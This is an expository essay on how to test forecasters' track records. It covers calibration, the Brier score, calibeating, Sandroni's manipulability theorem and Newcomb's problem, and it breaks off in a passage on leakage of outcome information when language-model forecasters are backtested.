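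Soal's career shows how an unimpressive record can make a later claim more believable. For years he reported that his telepathy experiments had found nothing, and he attacked the American researcher J. B. Rhine for lax methods. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* quotes West and Markwick's description of him as apparently cautious and "dismissive of the credulous". When he announced that he had found telepathy after all, people had more reason to listen to him than to an enthusiast. He need not have planned this, and may just have grown tired of failing.

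In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes an enemy. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, consider insiders and financial "gurus" whose private information is sometimes wrong. Their followers can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so a manipulator can mislead them, lose only some of his credibility, and do it again.

In a hypothetical example, an honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time. A manipulator has equally good information but deliberately reverses one tip in ten, so his tips are right 74% of the time. A checker who accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest adviser needs about 290 audited tips to have an 80% chance of catching the manipulator. At one tip a week, collecting that many takes more than five years.

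## Tests that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says "50%" every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days he says it, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern and alternates between "100%" and "0%" is also perfectly calibrated, and she is right every day.

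Economists and statisticians who have studied this problem call a test *manipulable* if someone who knows nothing about the subject can be nearly sure to pass it, whatever happens.

### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. The man who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the woman who knows the pattern scores 0. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the difference by splitting the score into two parts. To do this, put all the days with the same forecast into one group and find out how often it rained in each group. Then

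Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain in each group. The *refinement score* measures how mixed the groups are. It is the average of f(1 − f), where f is the share of a group's days on which it rained. A group scores 0 if it rained on all or none of its days and 0.25 if it rained on half of them. Larger groups count for more in both averages, and lower scores are better.

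| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day is badly calibrated, but he separates the two perfectly. Once you know this pattern, you can take his "75%" to mean certain rain. You can't correct a forecaster who always says 50% this way, because he gives wet and dry days the same forecast. Foster and Hart therefore treat this ability to sort days, called refinement, as the sign of expertise.

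But refinement alone is not an adequate test. A forecaster who never states the same probability twice, saying 50.1% one day and 50.2% the next, has only one day in each group, so he gets a perfect refinement score of 0 even if he knows nothing. His calibration score will be poor instead. A checker therefore needs the whole Brier score, and splitting it into calibration and refinement is informative only if the groups are large.

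### How to be calibrated whatever the weather

A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated only if it rains half the time. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that, for any precision you choose, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use a partly random method to be calibrated to that precision in the long run, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), many journals rejected their paper without review, on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". The paper came out seven years after the first technical report.

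Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game:

1. Imagine an opponent, the "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains. He can act at random, and he can take account of all the past weather and forecasts.
2. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's method, he could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest forecast on a fixed list. Over enough days he would be close to calibrated.
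3. With a fixed number of days and a fixed list of forecasts, each player has only finitely many strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games like this. If a player has a good enough reply to every random method his opponent might use, he also has a single random method that does equally well against all of them.
4. So the forecaster has one method that keeps him close to calibrated against every rainmaker, including one whose method he doesn't know.

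Such a swap isn't valid in general. Every child has a mother, as Hart points out, but no woman is the mother of all children. It works here because the game is finite and the players may act at random. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, so a gap of ten percentage points takes at most 1,000 days.

The forecaster has to randomize his forecasts because a rainmaker who could predict them could make them inaccurate. The rainmaker would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

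Hart's proof shows that a suitable method exists but doesn't give one. Other researchers have found simple methods. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, describe one for a forecaster who says only "25%" or "75%". He wants rain on no more than half of his 25% days and at least half of his 75% days, so that each forecast is within 25 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain. Suppose that after 100 days he has said 75% on 40 days, 16 of them wet, and 25% on 60 days, 36 of them wet. The 75% days are 4 wet days short of half, and the 25% days have 6 too many. For his next forecast, he says 25% with probability 4/10 and 75% with probability 6/10. If either forecast has no such error, he uses that one. With these odds, the expected effects on the two errors balance whether the next day is wet or dry, and the errors shrink towards zero as a share of all days. The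 forecaster needs a record of past rain and a source of random numbers, but no knowledge of meteorology.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if the forecasts are calibrated and you always do what would be best if they were correct, you couldn't have done noticeably better by choosing some other action on all the days with a given forecast. This holds whatever you want from the weather, as long as there is a limit to how much you can gain or lose in one day. But if you rely on the man who always says 50%, you still miss everything you could have gained by knowing which days would be wet.

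### Calibeating

A forecaster who used a method like Pomatto's would have to ignore anything he knew about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether he could become calibrated without losing his expertise. This is easy once the outcomes are known. If it rained on 40% of the days when he said 70%, he can change all those forecasts to 40%, and do the same for every other forecast value. The calibration score then falls to zero, and the refinement score doesn't change because the days are still grouped the same way.

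They found that a simple rule does nearly as well without hindsight. The rule replaces each probability the forecaster states with the frequency of rain on the *earlier* days when he stated the same one. In the long run, the new Brier score is no higher than the old refinement score, for any weather and any forecasts. They call this "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the whole of the old calibration score. In the alternating weather, the rule would soon turn 75% and 25% into 100% and 0%. It wouldn't help the man who says 50%, because it only changes the probability given to each group of days and can't separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

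Bad calibration is therefore no reason to dismiss a forecaster who sorts cases well, because anyone can correct it. A good Brier score may also reflect someone else's expertise, because a person who knows nothing can take an expert's forecasts, apply the rule and publish better ones.

The new forecasts may themselves be badly calibrated, though Foster and Hart also give a more complicated, partly random method that avoids this. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibeating is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning, in which a program has to do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Their method runs a separate copy of a learning program for each probability the forecaster states. Because it lacks hindsight, the method falls short of the best choices, and its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of different probabilities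 the forecaster uses and to the logarithm of the number of days. They prove that no method can make it grow more slowly. The shortfall per day shrinks towards zero, but slowly for a forecaster who uses hundreds of different probabilities. They also show how to calibeat many forecasters at once, with each extra forecaster adding little to the shortfall.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual measure, which squares the errors, is also calibrated by every proper score with a limit on the penalty for one forecast. Calibeating doesn't carry over in this way. They construct forecasts that match another forecaster's refinement on the Brier score but do worse than that forecaster's on a different proper score. Avoiding this requires grouping the days by both forecasters' statements together, for instance all the days when the original said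 70% and the replacement said 40%, and calibeating those smaller groups.

### Experts who say less than they know

Another weakness of calibration tests is that an expert can pass while withholding much of what she knows. In an example from Jain and Perchet's *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2026), the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. She could instead blur these into 60% and 40% by sometimes giving the lower forecast after a wet day and the higher one after a dry day. Over ten days in their example, both sets of forecasts pass a calibration test, while forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. Jain and Perchet prove more generally that, in the long run, an expert who has to stay calibrated can merge her forecasts but can't make them more extreme than her knowledge justifies.

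A forecaster may have a reason to merge days with different chances into one forecast. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever a client buys a share, and the client buys whenever she gives it at least a 60% chance of beating the market. The true chance is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the rest. If she tells the truth, he buys on half the days. But she can say 60% on all the good days and half of the bad ones, and 20% on the remaining bad days. The share beats the market on 60% of the "60%" days, so she is still perfectly calibrated, and her client buys on three days out of four.

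Her Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Someone who knew that 0.16 was possible would catch her, but the client can't tell from her record alone that it was. He might find out by comparing her score with that of another analyst who forecasts the same share and earns no commission.

### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration is only one test, and a checker might hope to invent a better one. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this is impossible for a very broad class of tests. A test here is any rule that takes a series of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". His theorem covers every test that meets two conditions:

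- It gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
- Someone who states the true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95%, *whatever process produces the outcomes*.

For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can use a random method that passes with practically the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. If he knew the process generating the outcomes, he could pass by stating the true probabilities, so for every process there is a method that works. The theorem then implies that a single random method works for all of them.

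The second condition rules out many ordinary tests, even though it sounds like simple fairness to experts. Suppose a test passes only forecasters with a Brier score below 0.20. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, someone who knows this will say 50% every time, score 0.25 and fail. The theorem doesn't apply to this test, because the test fails some people who know the true probabilities.

A longer record doesn't solve the problem. Eran Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result also holds for tests that never have to reach a verdict, provided they use only the forecasts the forecaster actually made. A checker can avoid this only by demanding more from the forecaster or assuming more about the situation.

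### Asking for the whole theory

A checker can ask the forecaster to state in advance what she would predict after every possible series of events, including those that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, show that a test must use such predictions to prevent an ignorant forecaster from passing.

Pomatto gives an example about swans. A forecaster announces a complete theory of the colours of the swans that people will see, one after another. The checker finds a number n such that, according to the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans will be white and a later one black. The forecaster fails if the first n swans are white and a later one is black. If the theory is that each swan is white with probability 99%, independently of the others, n is 299. If that probability is 50%, n is 5.

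Someone who announces the true theory has less than a 5% chance of failing. But picking a theory at random from a list can't keep a forecaster safe, whatever the list. Take the largest n of any theory on it. If that many white swans appear, followed by a black one, every theory on the list fails. The checker needs the whole theory to find n, because n depends on what the forecaster would have predicted if no black swan had turned up.

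Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, construct a more elaborate version in which every random method fails on a very large set of sequences. "Large" is used in a technical sense that doesn't measure how probable those sequences are. They don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also point out that, for any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can be almost certain to pass if one of them produces the outcomes. In the swan example, someone who picks from ten theories fails only if a long run of white swans ends with a black one, which may be very unlikely. Also, few real forecasters could write down what they would say after every possible series of events.

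### Assuming more about the outcomes or the forecaster

Another way to keep ignorant forecasters from being sure of passing is to assume something about how the outcomes arise. Suppose everyone agrees that the outcomes are independent tosses of one coin, and the expert claims to know its bias. The checker can ask her to name the bias beforehand, then toss the coin 1,000 times and pass her if she was within five percentage points of the frequency of heads. An expert who knows the bias passes more than 99% of the time. An ignorant person can't be sure of passing, because he has to name one number and the bias could be anything.

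Small changes to the assumption can undo this result. Suppose the coin's bias was drawn by lottery, and the expert claims to know only the lottery's odds. She then learns about the coin from the tosses, as anyone else could. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, show that an ignorant forecaster can again pass every finite test that is fair to such an expert. They also construct a test that the ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but it requires an endless series of tosses.

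The checker can also assume that the ignorant forecaster has limited computing power. Sandroni's theorem shows that a method of passing exists, but not that anyone could carry it out. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that exploits this. They treat the string of 0s and 1s as a coded message. If it contains a large number followed by that number's prime factors, the checker calculates the probability the forecaster gave to those factors after the number appeared, and fails him if it was very low. Someone who states the true probabilities rarely fails, because things she considers very improbable rarely happen. But to be safe on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give a reasonable probability to the right factors of any number. His method could then be used to factor large numbers, which many commercial codes rely on being too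 hard to do. A second test in the paper would require him to solve problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

Fortnow and Vohra show that an ignorant forecaster can't feasibly pass every fair test. The test they use to show this has little practical use, because it needs outcomes that encode the factors of large numbers, and outcomes such as rain and election results don't. An ignorant forecaster can still pass a calibration test with Pomatto's simple method, and *Expressible inspections* (2013) classes all the practical tests in this literature as ones he can manipulate.

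### Testing forecasters against each other

A checker who can't judge a single forecaster may still be able to tell which of two is informed. Suppose that over 20 days one forecaster says 80% each day and another says 50%, and it rains on 16 of them. The first forecaster gave this sequence of outcomes a probability 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47 times as high as the second did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple reputation-style test can identify the informed forecaster, to any desired reliability, within a fixed number of periods. The checker doesn't need to know the true probabilities or what the forecasters would have said in other circumstances.

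Comparing two forecasters works only if one of them is informed. Otherwise, the winner may only be the less ignorant one. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant forecasters, acting independently, can both pass a comparative test, even with endless data.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a different comparison, *cross-calibration*, which Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed. The checker groups the days by what all the forecasters said. For example, she finds out how often it rained on the days when Ann said 70% and Ben said 40%. The frequency can't match both forecasts, so if there are many such days, at least one of the two forecasters must fail. Someone who states the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. Barreras and Riascos report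 that ignorant forecasters can't pass this test if the checker restricts the kinds of forecast they may make.

Cross-calibration takes a lot of data. If two forecasters each choose from eleven probabilities, there are 121 possible pairs, and the checker needs many days for each pair that comes up often. The forecasters also have to state their probabilities at the same time, since otherwise an ignorant one can copy an expert and pass too.

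### Contracts that only the informed accept

A checker could also offer forecasters a contract and see who accepts it. Suppose she pays £100 for a forecast and charges a £1,000 penalty if the forecaster fails her test. An expert who knows the truth fails 1% of the time, so he expects to gain £90. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can expect to gain about as much and will accept too. If it isn't, in the worst case he is almost certain to fail, with an expected loss of nearly £900.

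That deters him only if he decides by looking at the worst case. Olszewski and Sandroni make this assumption, and acknowledge that a less pessimistic person might accept. Barreras and Riascos rely on the same assumption. Their contract pays each of two experts according to how far his Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. Nobody can expect a better Brier score than someone who knows the true probabilities, so an informed expert expects at least the bonus. An ignorant expert has to fear that his rival is informed. The contract can work even with a single event, but two ignorant experts who give the same forecast will both collect the bonus.

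In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) use a different model of expertise, in which an expert may know no more than anyone else at first but knows how to find out. They cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that people who more often revised their forecasts also looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

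Suppose a new treatment succeeds in either 75% or 25% of cases, and nobody knows which. An expert can run a pilot study that identifies the right rate 75% of the time. A contract pays £350 to whoever accepts it. That person must say whether success or failure is less likely in the next case, and pays £800 if the outcome they named occurs. A charlatan who doesn't know which rate is right has a 50% chance of paying, so he expects to lose £50 and should refuse. An expert who runs the study and names the outcome it makes less likely has a 37.5% chance of paying. She gains £50 on average before the cost of the study, so she accepts if the study costs less than that.

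The contract won't deter a charlatan who is confident for no good reason. If he thinks one of the outcomes has less than about a 44% chance, he expects to make money and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert would accept can deter charlatans of every opinion. If experts can't learn anything new after accepting, any contract they would all accept will attract every charlatan too.

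### How much this matters for real records

Forecasters probably use these strategies rarely. It is much easier to deceive by deleting misses or making vague predictions. To manipulate a test, a forecaster also has to know beforehand which test the checker will use, or at least how likely she is to choose each one. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the impossibility results as conceptual, because the results show that such strategies exist but not how to construct them.

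A forecaster who knows nothing doesn't need such a strategy to be calibrated, however, since stating a steady base rate is enough. If a firm advertises only a calibration chart, you therefore have very little reason to think it knows anything, and you should ask how its Brier score compares with that of a reference forecast.

How far the forecaster beats the benchmark also matters. Pomatto mentions a test that a forecaster passes if his theory gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no outcomes and the benchmark treats them as coin tosses, giving each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He passes unless the sequence he ruled out occurs.

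The forecaster who knows nothing wins by only a tenth of a per cent, so a checker can stop him by requiring a bigger margin. The checker could require him to assign the actual outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark did. If the benchmark is correct, he then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing, whatever method he uses. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply because this test fails some experts who know the true probabilities. An expert who knows that the outcomes really are coin tosses will make the same forecasts as the benchmark and fail. Rejecting her does the customer no harm, because he can get the same forecasts from the benchmark.

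## A predictor of your own choice: Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already forecast your choice and has put money in a box or left it empty depending on the forecast. Your choice may therefore be evidence about whether the box contains money. Carrying an umbrella, by contrast, neither makes it rain nor tells you anything new about whether it will.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to a physicist, William Newcomb. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) describe it this way in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box beside it holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has been right 90% of the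 time.

You can argue for taking one box because most one-boxers get $1 million and most two-boxers get $1,000. You can also argue for taking both, because the million is already there or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more. Nozick's reply to the letters that Scientific American received about the problem appears in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to solve the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 recommended cheating, or thought the problem impossible or inconsistent.

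Followers of *evidential decision theory* usually take one box because they treat their choice as evidence about what that box contains, while followers of *causal decision theory* usually take both because they consider only what their choice can cause.

### What "usually right" leaves out

Most versions of the problem describe the predictor's record in a few words. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, quotes a 2018 statement by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that mentions only "an excellent track record". In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), Mackie supposes that the predictor has been right about everyone who has played so far. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), Slezak supposes that it is right 95% of the time.

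An evidential theorist needs two other numbers. Let h be the chance that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that you one-box, and let f be the chance that it expected one-boxing, given that you take both. On average, you can then expect

one-boxing: h × $1,000,000

two-boxing: f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing pays more on average if h − f is greater than 0.001. This difference is the Peirce score from Finley's tornado forecasts, with one-boxing in place of tornadoes. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player, an accuracy above 50.05% is enough, as many of Gardner's readers worked out. At 90% accuracy, Schmidtz and Wright calculate expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These calculations assume that every extra dollar is worth the same to you. Mackie cut the prize to $10,000 because he wasn't sure that a million dollars would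 be a blessing, which raises the threshold for h − f to 0.1.

Overall accuracy doesn't determine h − f. Suppose 1,000 people play and 950 one-box. Clara predicts one-boxing for everybody, so she is right 950 times. Dan is right about 95% of the one-boxers and 95% of the two-boxers. Both can truthfully report 95% accuracy.

| | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| h | 1 | 0.95 |
| f | 1 | 0.05 |
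| h − f | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average for one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Average for two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $51,000 |

Clara fills the box for everyone, so even an evidential theorist should take both boxes against her. An evidential theorist who takes both boxes against Dan gives up about $900,000.

Levi drew attention to this gap in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). As Schmidtz and Wright report his argument, "right 90% of the time" is naturally read to mean that 90% of the players whom the predictor expected to one-box did so. But the player needs to know what share of the one-boxers the predictor expected to one-box, and Levi proved that 90% for one of these doesn't imply 90% for the other. For example, 95% of the players Clara expected to one-box did so, although she made the same prediction for everybody. Sherry and Levin disagreed about a similar ambiguity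 in the cab witness's "80% reliable".

The gap remains even if 90% of *both* kinds of prediction come true. Suppose the predictor expects 9,900 of 10,000 players to one-box and 100 to take both:

| | Expected to one-box | Expected to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 8,910 | 10 |
| Took both | 990 | 90 |

Nearly all the one-boxers found the million, but so did 990 of the 1,080 two-boxers. One-boxing still pays more on average, but by about $81,000 instead of $799,000. If the predictor predicted two-boxing for fewer than about one player in 9,000, two-boxing would pay more.

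You need to know how common each prediction or each choice is to calculate h and f from Levi's reading. You can take a frequency from earlier players, but you may not be typical of them. Levi also argues, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, that people who are still deciding shouldn't assign probabilities to their own options. If he is right, you can't use your own estimate of how likely you are to one-box instead.

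Schmidtz and Wright mention Levi's point in a note and then assume, as most people do, that h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. That assumption is reasonable for setting up a puzzle, but a player couldn't learn it from being told that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

### When nobody has tried the other choice

A perfect record can still leave out half of what the player needs. Suppose five people have played, and each took both boxes and went home with $1,000. The predictor was right every time and f appears to be low, but nobody has one-boxed, so the record contains no evidence about h. A host who doesn't own a million dollars would have produced the same results, so these five games shouldn't change how likely you think it is that the million exists.

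An evidential theorist might one-box anyway. If two-boxers never find the million, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as a one-boxer's chance of finding it is above one in 1,000. A dishonest host can exploit this, because he keeps the $1,000 whenever a player one-boxes. He can also lower the required chance by promising a larger prize. With $1 billion, it falls to one in a million, so a player should become more suspicious as the promised sum rises.

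If instead every player so far has one-boxed and found the million, then h is high but f is unknown. The host may be a good judge of character, or may fill the box for everyone, as Clara does.

A few players who made the less popular choice can be enough, because the threshold for h − f is only 0.001. Suppose three people have taken both boxes and all found the opaque one empty. By the usual 5% standard, f could still be as high as 63%. Even so, if there were many one-boxers and nearly all of them found the million, h − f would be far above the threshold.

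Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a much better record. His player has faced the boxes 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Sometimes he took both boxes and sometimes one, and the predictor, "Professor Laplace", was right every time. The player has seen what follows each choice, and he knows the professor can't simply be sorting people into types, because he has made both choices himself.

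Random choices are useful for the same reason as in a drug trial, where treatments are assigned by chance so that a difference in results is probably due to the treatment. If a player tossed a coin after the predictor had left, and the contents of the box still matched the coin, he would have good reason to think that something connected his choice to the box. But the usual rules discourage this experiment. In the version Gardner printed, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to decide at random. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests supposing instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses.

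### Explaining a perfect record

*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a forum post, replaces the usual superintelligent predictor with a PhD student from a local university who has somehow made 1,000 correct predictions. Most people would want to know how he did it, and their choice should partly depend on the answer.

The student probably wasn't just lucky. If players split as Gardner's letter writers did, someone who always predicted one-boxing would have less than one chance in a trillion of being right even 100 times in a row, and someone who tossed a coin would have a smaller chance still. If the student was just lucky, his next prediction would be unrelated to your choice, and you should take both boxes.

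Trickery is much more plausible. In *Is Omega Impossible?*, a forum discussion that calls the predictor Omega, the original poster says he would one-box because he thinks Omega is a con man. A stage magician can get a signed card into a sealed envelope through a slit, and a box could have a similar opening. The poster calls 100 correct answers out of 100 "pathetic" evidence that Omega isn't cheating. He has a point, because a competent cheat could produce the same score, as with Mrs Stewart's card guesses.

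If someone changes the box's contents after you choose, you should take one box whichever decision theory you accept, because your choice causes the million to be there. Slezak quotes the philosopher McKay, who thinks a sufficiently reliable predictor would make you doubt that your choice has no influence, and might lead you to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating".

The host might instead have cheated by using accomplices as the earlier players. If they did what he told them to do, his predictions about them were bound to come true, and their results are no guide to yours. Two-boxing at least gets you the $1,000 you can see, and it can't cost you the million unless the host has some other way of knowing what you will do.

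The predictor could also have asked people what they would do and believed the answers. This would beat chance because some people are honest. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* observes that the right response is then to promise to take one box but take both. Even an evidential theorist can agree. Among players in general, taking one box is evidence of having promised to, but you already know what you promised, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction.

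Another commenter says he could predict from Eliezer Yudkowsky's public writings that Yudkowsky would one-box. Someone replies that if Yudkowsky knew the prediction rested only on those writings, he should take both boxes, because he can see what the writings suggest before he chooses. But this works only if he knows all the evidence the predictor used. Some of Gardner's readers had a similar plan for a predictor that watched them deliberate. They would try to decide on one box, then change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor, which could foresee the change of mind.

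The remaining possibility is a *common cause*. The predictor might have scanned your brain and found a state that both led it to fill the box and will lead you to one-box. Nozick compares this to the case of a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also causes a taste for academic life. The man would slightly prefer to be an academic, but considers becoming a baseball player because athletes are less likely to have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since a change of career can't change who his father is.

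In the table, "evidential" and "causal" stand for people who follow each theory and who know that the explanation is true:

| Why the predictor has been right | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | both boxes | both boxes |
| Most people one-box and it always predicts that | both boxes | both boxes |
| Earlier players were accomplices | both boxes | both boxes |
| It believed what players told it | both boxes | both boxes |
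| Someone changes the contents after the choice | one box | one box |
| It read a brain state that also leads to the choice | one box | both boxes |

The two theories disagree only about the brain scan. Even there, an evidential theorist who already knew which brain state he was in would take both boxes, because his choice would give him no further evidence about it. In the other cases, finding out how the predictor works matters more than choosing the right decision theory.

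Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two conflicting recommendations assume different probabilistic links between choice and prediction.

### Can the story simply stipulate the accuracy?

Many philosophers would object that checking the predictor's track record is irrelevant, because the problem is a thought experiment and its author can make the predictor as reliable and honest as he likes. In the Omega discussion, one reply is that the problem assumes you are already sure of both. Another compares doubting Omega to saying, when the trolley problem asks whether you would kill one person or let five die, that you always carry a grenade and would blow up the track.

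Slezak makes the same objection to McKay, who he thinks isn't free to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle. He also objects to common-cause explanations. If the predictor scans your brain before you decide, you might still change your mind, and if it has to read the decision itself, the decision would have to affect the past. He concludes that the problem is incoherent, like an Escher staircase, and that neither choice is right.

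This argument works better against an infallible predictor than against the one Slezak describes. A predictor that is right 95% of the time only needs to find an earlier brain state that leads to the expected choice in 95% of cases, and the people who change their minds can make up the other 5%. Leslie explains Professor Laplace's predictions with a computer model of the player and his surroundings that runs faster than the player does. This is harder to arrange, but it also involves no influence on the past. Leslie admits that such a model would be extraordinarily difficult to build, and that scanning a brain in enough detail might mean destroying it with X-rays.

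An author may stipulate a reliable predictor, but should say how often it is right about each kind of player, since "right 95% of the time" describes both Clara and Dan. The author should also rule out tampering with the box. In Arbital's version, Omega also never plays with the same person twice, so players have no incentive to one-box now in order to look like one-boxers in a later game.

Once the author has made these stipulations, the player can no longer answer the problem by doubting the predictor. But the player now knows things he could not have learned from any list of correct predictions. The clearest example is what *Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopedia article, calls the limit case, where the predictor is infallible. According to the article, Nozick defended one-boxing in the limit case and two-boxing otherwise. No record can show that a player is in the limit case, because even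 a long perfect run is compatible with a small error rate.

The person who started the Omega thread feared that an AI built to accept such a predictor at face value would fall for con men. Others answered that these problems are idealised tests of decision theories, and that nobody is proposing an AI that can't recognise a con man. Both can be right, because a decision theory should give a sensible answer when the predictor is reliable, but that answer doesn't help a player recognise a reliable predictor.

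### Does the accuracy matter at all?

Causal decision theorists have a shorter answer to questions about the record, which is that they don't need it. Let m be the chance that the million is already in the box. If your choice can't affect the contents, m is the same whatever you do, and you can expect

one-boxing: m × $1,000,000

two-boxing: m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Neither h nor f appears, so the choice is the same with Clara as with Dan. Leslie quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Scientific American, thought one-boxers were comparing the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what one person would get from each choice.

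The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that one-boxers end up rich. Gibbard and Harper, two defenders of causal decision theory, answer that someone who is good at predicting irrational behaviour can reward people for it. Slezak, who cites this answer, thinks it begs the question, because an action that reliably makes you rich doesn't look irrational. But Gibbard and Harper can reply that any particular one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if he had taken both boxes, provided the contents really were fixed.

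Leslie doesn't think this settles the matter. He imagines a symmetrical universe in which a double on the other side makes the same movements he does. He can't cause the double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that it does by throwing one himself, and he thinks this is just as useful as causing it. Likewise, a player can ensure what the computer model of him has already chosen. Lewis would reply that the player still can't change what is in the box. They agree about the facts of the case, so a better track record wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

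A record can still matter to a causal theorist who isn't certain that the contents are fixed. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the opaque one. If they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take just the opaque box. If that box then became transparent, they would take both, because they could see that its contents didn't depend on what they did next.

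It takes surprisingly little doubt to change the choice. Suppose a causal theorist gives probability t to a hidden mechanism that leaves the million for one-boxers and removes it for two-boxers. If the mechanism exists, one-boxing gains him $999,000. If it doesn't, one-boxing costs him $1,000. His expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

t × $999,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000 = t × $1,000,000 − $1,000

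This is positive if t is above 0.001. So a causal theorist should take one box if they have seen a long perfect record that includes both choices and think there is even a 1% chance of a trapdoor. With Mackie's $10,000 prize, that chance would have to be above 10%.

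## The records of AI forecasters

The developer of an AI forecaster can produce a long track record in an afternoon by asking the system about last year's events as if they were still in the future. Even if she reports every answer and grades it correctly, the record may exaggerate the system's ability, because the system may have had access to information about the outcomes. This risk is particularly high with language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can often search the web.

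### How a backtest works

Testing a forecaster on past events is called backtesting. It usually goes like this:

1. The tester picks a past date, say 1 January 2025, and a model whose training text supposedly ends before then.
2. She collects questions that someone could have asked on that date and that she can now answer.
3. She lets the model search for news, but only on pages dated before 1 January 2025.
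4. The model gives a probability for each question.
5. She scores the probabilities against the outcomes.

A live test of the same questions could take months or years. A developer can also rerun a backtest after changing the system, which wouldn't work with a human forecaster, who can't forget the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, nevertheless consider live testing the gold standard, because the outcomes can leak into a backtest at each of the first three steps.

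### Training data from after the cutoff

Developers state a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model's information may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the model has no information from after that date. The date may apply only to the main stage of training, and later training on users' preferences can add newer information.

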